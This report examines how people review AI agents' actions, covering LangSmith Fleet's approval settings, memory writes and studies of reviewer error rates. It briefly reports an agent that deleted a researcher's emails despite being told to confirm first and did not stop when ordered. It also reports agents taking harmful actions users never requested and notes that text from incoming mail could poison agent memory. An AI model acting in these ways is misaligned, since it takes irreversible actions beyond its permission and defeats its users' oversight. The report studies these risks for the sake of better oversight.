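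An assistant has to generalise like this to learn anything, but the same edit or dismissal can have different reasons. Lance may have shortened the tax call because he prefers short meetings, or because he was busy that Tuesday. He may dismiss the renewal notice because he doesn't care about renewals, or because he has already cancelled the subscription. If the model infers the wrong reason for dismissing the renewal notice, the assistant could ignore the next one, and Lance would never see the result of his correction.

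A later memory prompt from LangChain addresses part of this by telling the model not to store temporary information. In its example, a user mentions playing basketball that evening, and the agent adds a calendar entry without saving anything to memory. This helps when the user gives a reason, but an edit from 45 to 30 doesn't include one.

Users can also inspect what the assistant has stored, though not necessarily where they review its work. In *Displaying updates to memory for email assistant with Gmail*, a question on LangChain's forum, someone who had taken the course wanted to watch the assistant learn. They had found the stored preferences in LangGraph Studio, a tool for developers, but saw no way to view them in the Agent Inbox. For Lance, the most useful addition would be a question after each edit: "Just this once, or always?" The course's assistant doesn't ask this, though LangSmith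 Fleet can require a person's approval before an agent changes its memory.

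## Reviewing many agents at once: LangSmith Fleet and the evidence on human approval

Lance, the user in the email course, reviews one agent that works only for him, but a company with dozens of agents has to decide who reviews each one and needs to know whether those people catch mistakes. LangSmith Fleet is LangChain's product for the first problem. Employees who don't program can create an agent in it by describing the job. LangChain opened it as a private preview in October 2025 under the name Agent Builder and renamed it in March 2026. According to LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026), agents had become so easy to make that the hard part was managing who owns each one, how it logs in to other software and who can check what it did.

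### Who reviews which agent

Fleet has two kinds of agent, which differ in whose accounts they use.

| | Claw | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts it uses | One fixed set, whoever runs it | Those of the person who runs it |
| LangChain's example | A Slack bot that creates issues in the team's project tracker | An agent that searches company documents, where each employee can open different ones |
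| Who reviews its actions | People with edit access to the agent | Only the person who ran it |

With an Assistant, private documents stay private, and the reviewer usually knows what the task was. But the person who wanted the action also approves it, so nobody gives a second opinion.

Employees who can only run a Claw can't approve its actions. Approval requires edit access, which also lets the reviewer change the agent's instructions, tools and settings. Anyone who can approve a refund can therefore also turn off the approval requirement. Finance departments usually separate those two powers, but Fleet has no review-only role in either its launch permissions or the simpler version of June 2026.

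### Auto, Ask and the memory exception

Each tool in Fleet is set to either "Auto", which lets it run without approval, or "Ask", which makes the agent pause for review. The reviewer can accept the action, or reject it and tell the agent what to change. This is easier to learn than the four responses in the original Agent Inbox, but a reviewer who wants to cut a refund from $120 to $60 has to reject it, explain why and review a second proposal. The setting also applies to every use of the tool, so a company that sets refunds to "Ask" has to review $5 refunds as well as $5,000 ones.

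Chase had moved his assistant's requests out of Slack because they got lost there, but Fleet sends requests there again. Since June 2026, a paused agent has posted a notice in the Slack thread that started it, according to LangChain's *LangSmith Fleet changelog* (2026). The current version adds "Approve" and "Deny" buttons to the thread. The Inbox still keeps the full list, so a request that scrolls out of sight in Slack isn't lost. However, the buttons make it easier to approve something without opening the agent's work. A company should also test whether they follow the Inbox's rules on who may review a Claw.

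By default, Fleet agents also need approval before saving anything to memory. For agents that run on a schedule, however, LangChain recommends switching this approval off "so the agent can persist information without manual intervention". Otherwise, an agent that starts at 3 a.m. would stop at its first attempt to save a memory and wait until someone was awake to approve it.

The advice removes review where it may matter most. Unlike a bad email, which does harm once, a bad memory can affect every later run, and nobody is watching a scheduled agent to notice. If the agent reads incoming mail, a stranger's text could also end up in its memory. Fleet could avoid the conflict by letting the agent finish its run with the old memory and holding the proposed changes for a person to check in the morning.

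In the Sequoia Capital interview, Chase said LangChain hoped to add a job that reads all of an agent's activity each night and updates its instructions. But when he described coding agents that revise another agent's prompt, he said a person reviews the change, which "keeps it on the rails".

### Checking the work afterwards

Actions on "Auto" get no review beforehand, so a company has to find mistakes later. Fleet makes this harder than it needs to be. It marks a conversation as unread each time an agent responds to a person in chat, but leaves it marked as read when an outside event or a schedule starts the agent, so the work nobody watched doesn't stand out in the list.

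LangSmith also stores a trace of each run, a step-by-step record of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. LangChain calls this an audit trail. Its cloud service keeps traces for 14 days by default. If a customer complains about a refund three weeks later, the record may be gone unless the company has exported it or arranged to keep it longer.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has adopted both the patterns and the inbox. Keshavanarayana's *AgentWatch* presents an agent that checks a company's cloud systems every 15 minutes, producing 96 reports a day. It posts to Slack and follows the notify, question and review patterns. All seven of the agent's tools are for monitoring, according to the full text reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AgentWatch*, so the review of changes to live systems is more planned than demonstrated. In September 2026, AWS released Pizza Bot, an inbox built on LangGraph.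 AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* describes three queues: "All", "Unread" for finished work and "Action" for work awaiting a decision. Scheduled work goes to "Unread" like any other finished work, which avoids Fleet's problem. More than 2,000 Amazon employees used earlier versions, but the public version is a community project without AWS support.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

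The largest set of figures on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject far more of the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39%. They may think harder about plans, or plans may be wrong more often.

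Researchers can distinguish careful approval from careless approval only if they know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop could be because testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests.

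Anthropic tested the same commands with auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so combining the two would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of work. Anthropic's figures from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing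 different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users have already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge (some reports fall into both groups). One such request was to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

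Experienced users still exercise control, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupted it more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. These users have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which is harder with an ambient agent that nobody is watching.

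### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In some tasks, the fault made the supplied checks fail. In others, the code passed the checks and participants had to find the fault themselves. The instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

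They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would not have identified the bad approvals. Time was a better sign, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

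Seeing the agent fail helped only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when a visible failure came immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern suggests that reviewers may miss faults in an inbox where nearly every request is fine.

Reviewers of real code also become more lenient over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

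Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing queue.

### How far the findings apply outside coding

Reviewing a coding agent's work is easier than reviewing an office assistant's in some ways and harder in others. A programmer can test code before accepting it, which Lance can't do with an email. But Lance can judge a reply to his accountant more easily than most people can judge a line of shell commands, and he may get ten requests a day where a programmer gets hundreds. The research also has a general weakness because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks.

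Two studies come closer to what an ambient agent does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that works in a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once, much as a Fleet user might. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two.

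The participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but they found its long record hard to pick up again. Any inbox has this problem, because a person who opens a request hours later has to reconstruct the situation before judging it. The researchers built a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tried it on twelve other people. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6. With so few participants, these are rough estimates, but they are a reason to test a better-looking approval screen before trusting it.

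*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to Fleet's settings. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model made the decisions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action.

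The group that set its own rules did worst. About 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead in that group, compared with about 40% when people decided on every action and 46% when the model decided (calculated from Yan's figures). The rules themselves allowed few of that group's unwanted actions. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran.

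These results differ from Anthropic's in two ways. People deciding case by case did at least as well as the model, perhaps because "delete this message" is easier to understand than a shell command. And the group with rules saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, without becoming more careful. Reducing approvals may be necessary to keep people's attention, but it isn't enough. The three designs differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the study why the third group approved so much.

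When a company using Fleet sets a tool to "Ask", it only postpones a safety decision, though this can feel like making one. If an agent should never delete anything, the company should remove the deletion tool.

### An instruction to ask first

Yan also describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

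This brief account illustrates the difference between an instruction and an enforced pause, though it can't show how often such incidents happen. An instruction is text in the model's prompt, and the model may misread it, give it too little weight or lose track of it during a long task. A working pause would have stopped the agent without the researcher having to intervene.

A Fleet user can make the same mistake by relying on a written instruction such as "always check with me before deleting anything." Only the "Ask" setting on the deletion tool makes the agent wait. Written instructions are even less reliable in Fleet because agents can change their own instructions. Agents can also give themselves new tools, so a company should check what setting those tools start with.

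An enforced pause would have guaranteed the researcher a chance to refuse the deletions, but it would not have saved the messages if she had approved the deletions without reading them.

### Fewer approvals, or every consequential action

The effect of attention is easy to calculate. Suppose that a company's agents propose 1,000 actions in a month and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 20 errors. (These figures are an illustration.)

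| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Caught | Go through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | about 3 | about 17 |

The reviewer reads 1,000 requests in every case, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. The company pays for the same amount of review whether 4 errors get through or 17.

Now suppose the company sends only the 100 riskiest actions to a person, who has time to read them properly and catches 80% of the errors among them. If those 100 contain 15 of the 20 errors, the reviewer catches 12 and 8 go through, compared with 12 that go through when a reviewer reads all 1,000 and catches 40%. If the 100 contain only 8 of the errors, about 14 go through, which is worse than reviewing everything. The two approaches perform equally well if the 100 contain 10 of the errors.

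So the case for fewer approvals assumes that the company can pick out the risky actions and that people read more carefully when they have less to read. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% over a session supports the second assumption, but Yan's experiment counts against it. Whether the company can pick out the risky actions also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

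Chase's preference for reviewing a first draft suits a research report, which a person can read in full before anyone acts on it. It suits a series of real-world actions less well, because the agent may already have taken some of them, such as sending emails, before the review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision while the agent is working, on the grounds that some errors are irreversible and that checking the output misses many of them. Users may also prefer this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment in which 48 participants favoured confirmations during a task over a single one at the end, though people may not prefer the method that best helps them find errors.

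Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also warn against using past approvals to reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Someone who has approved the same kind of request 50 times may want it to run automatically, or may just be tired of being asked. If the agent took that fatigue as permission, it would remove review where it was already weakest.

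The strongest argument for reviewing every consequential action is that an error count doesn't measure how serious each error is. A wrong label on a newsletter and a contract sent to the wrong client each count as one error in the table, but a company would accept a hundred of the first to avoid one of the second. It makes sense to choose actions for review by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them, even when the agent rarely gets them wrong.

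Both sides would require approval for a $5,000 refund but not for a calendar lookup. They disagree about the many actions in between, such as routine replies and small refunds. These make up most of an email agent's work, since nearly every task ends in an email that nobody can take back. Fleet's "Ask" setting treats all of those emails alike. It would be better to run an automated check on every outgoing email and send a person only the ones that mention money, go to a new recipient or fail the check, with the source documents beside the draft.

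A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by copying Anthropic's experiment. Each month, it can place a few harmless test requests with known errors in the queue and count how many its reviewers reject.
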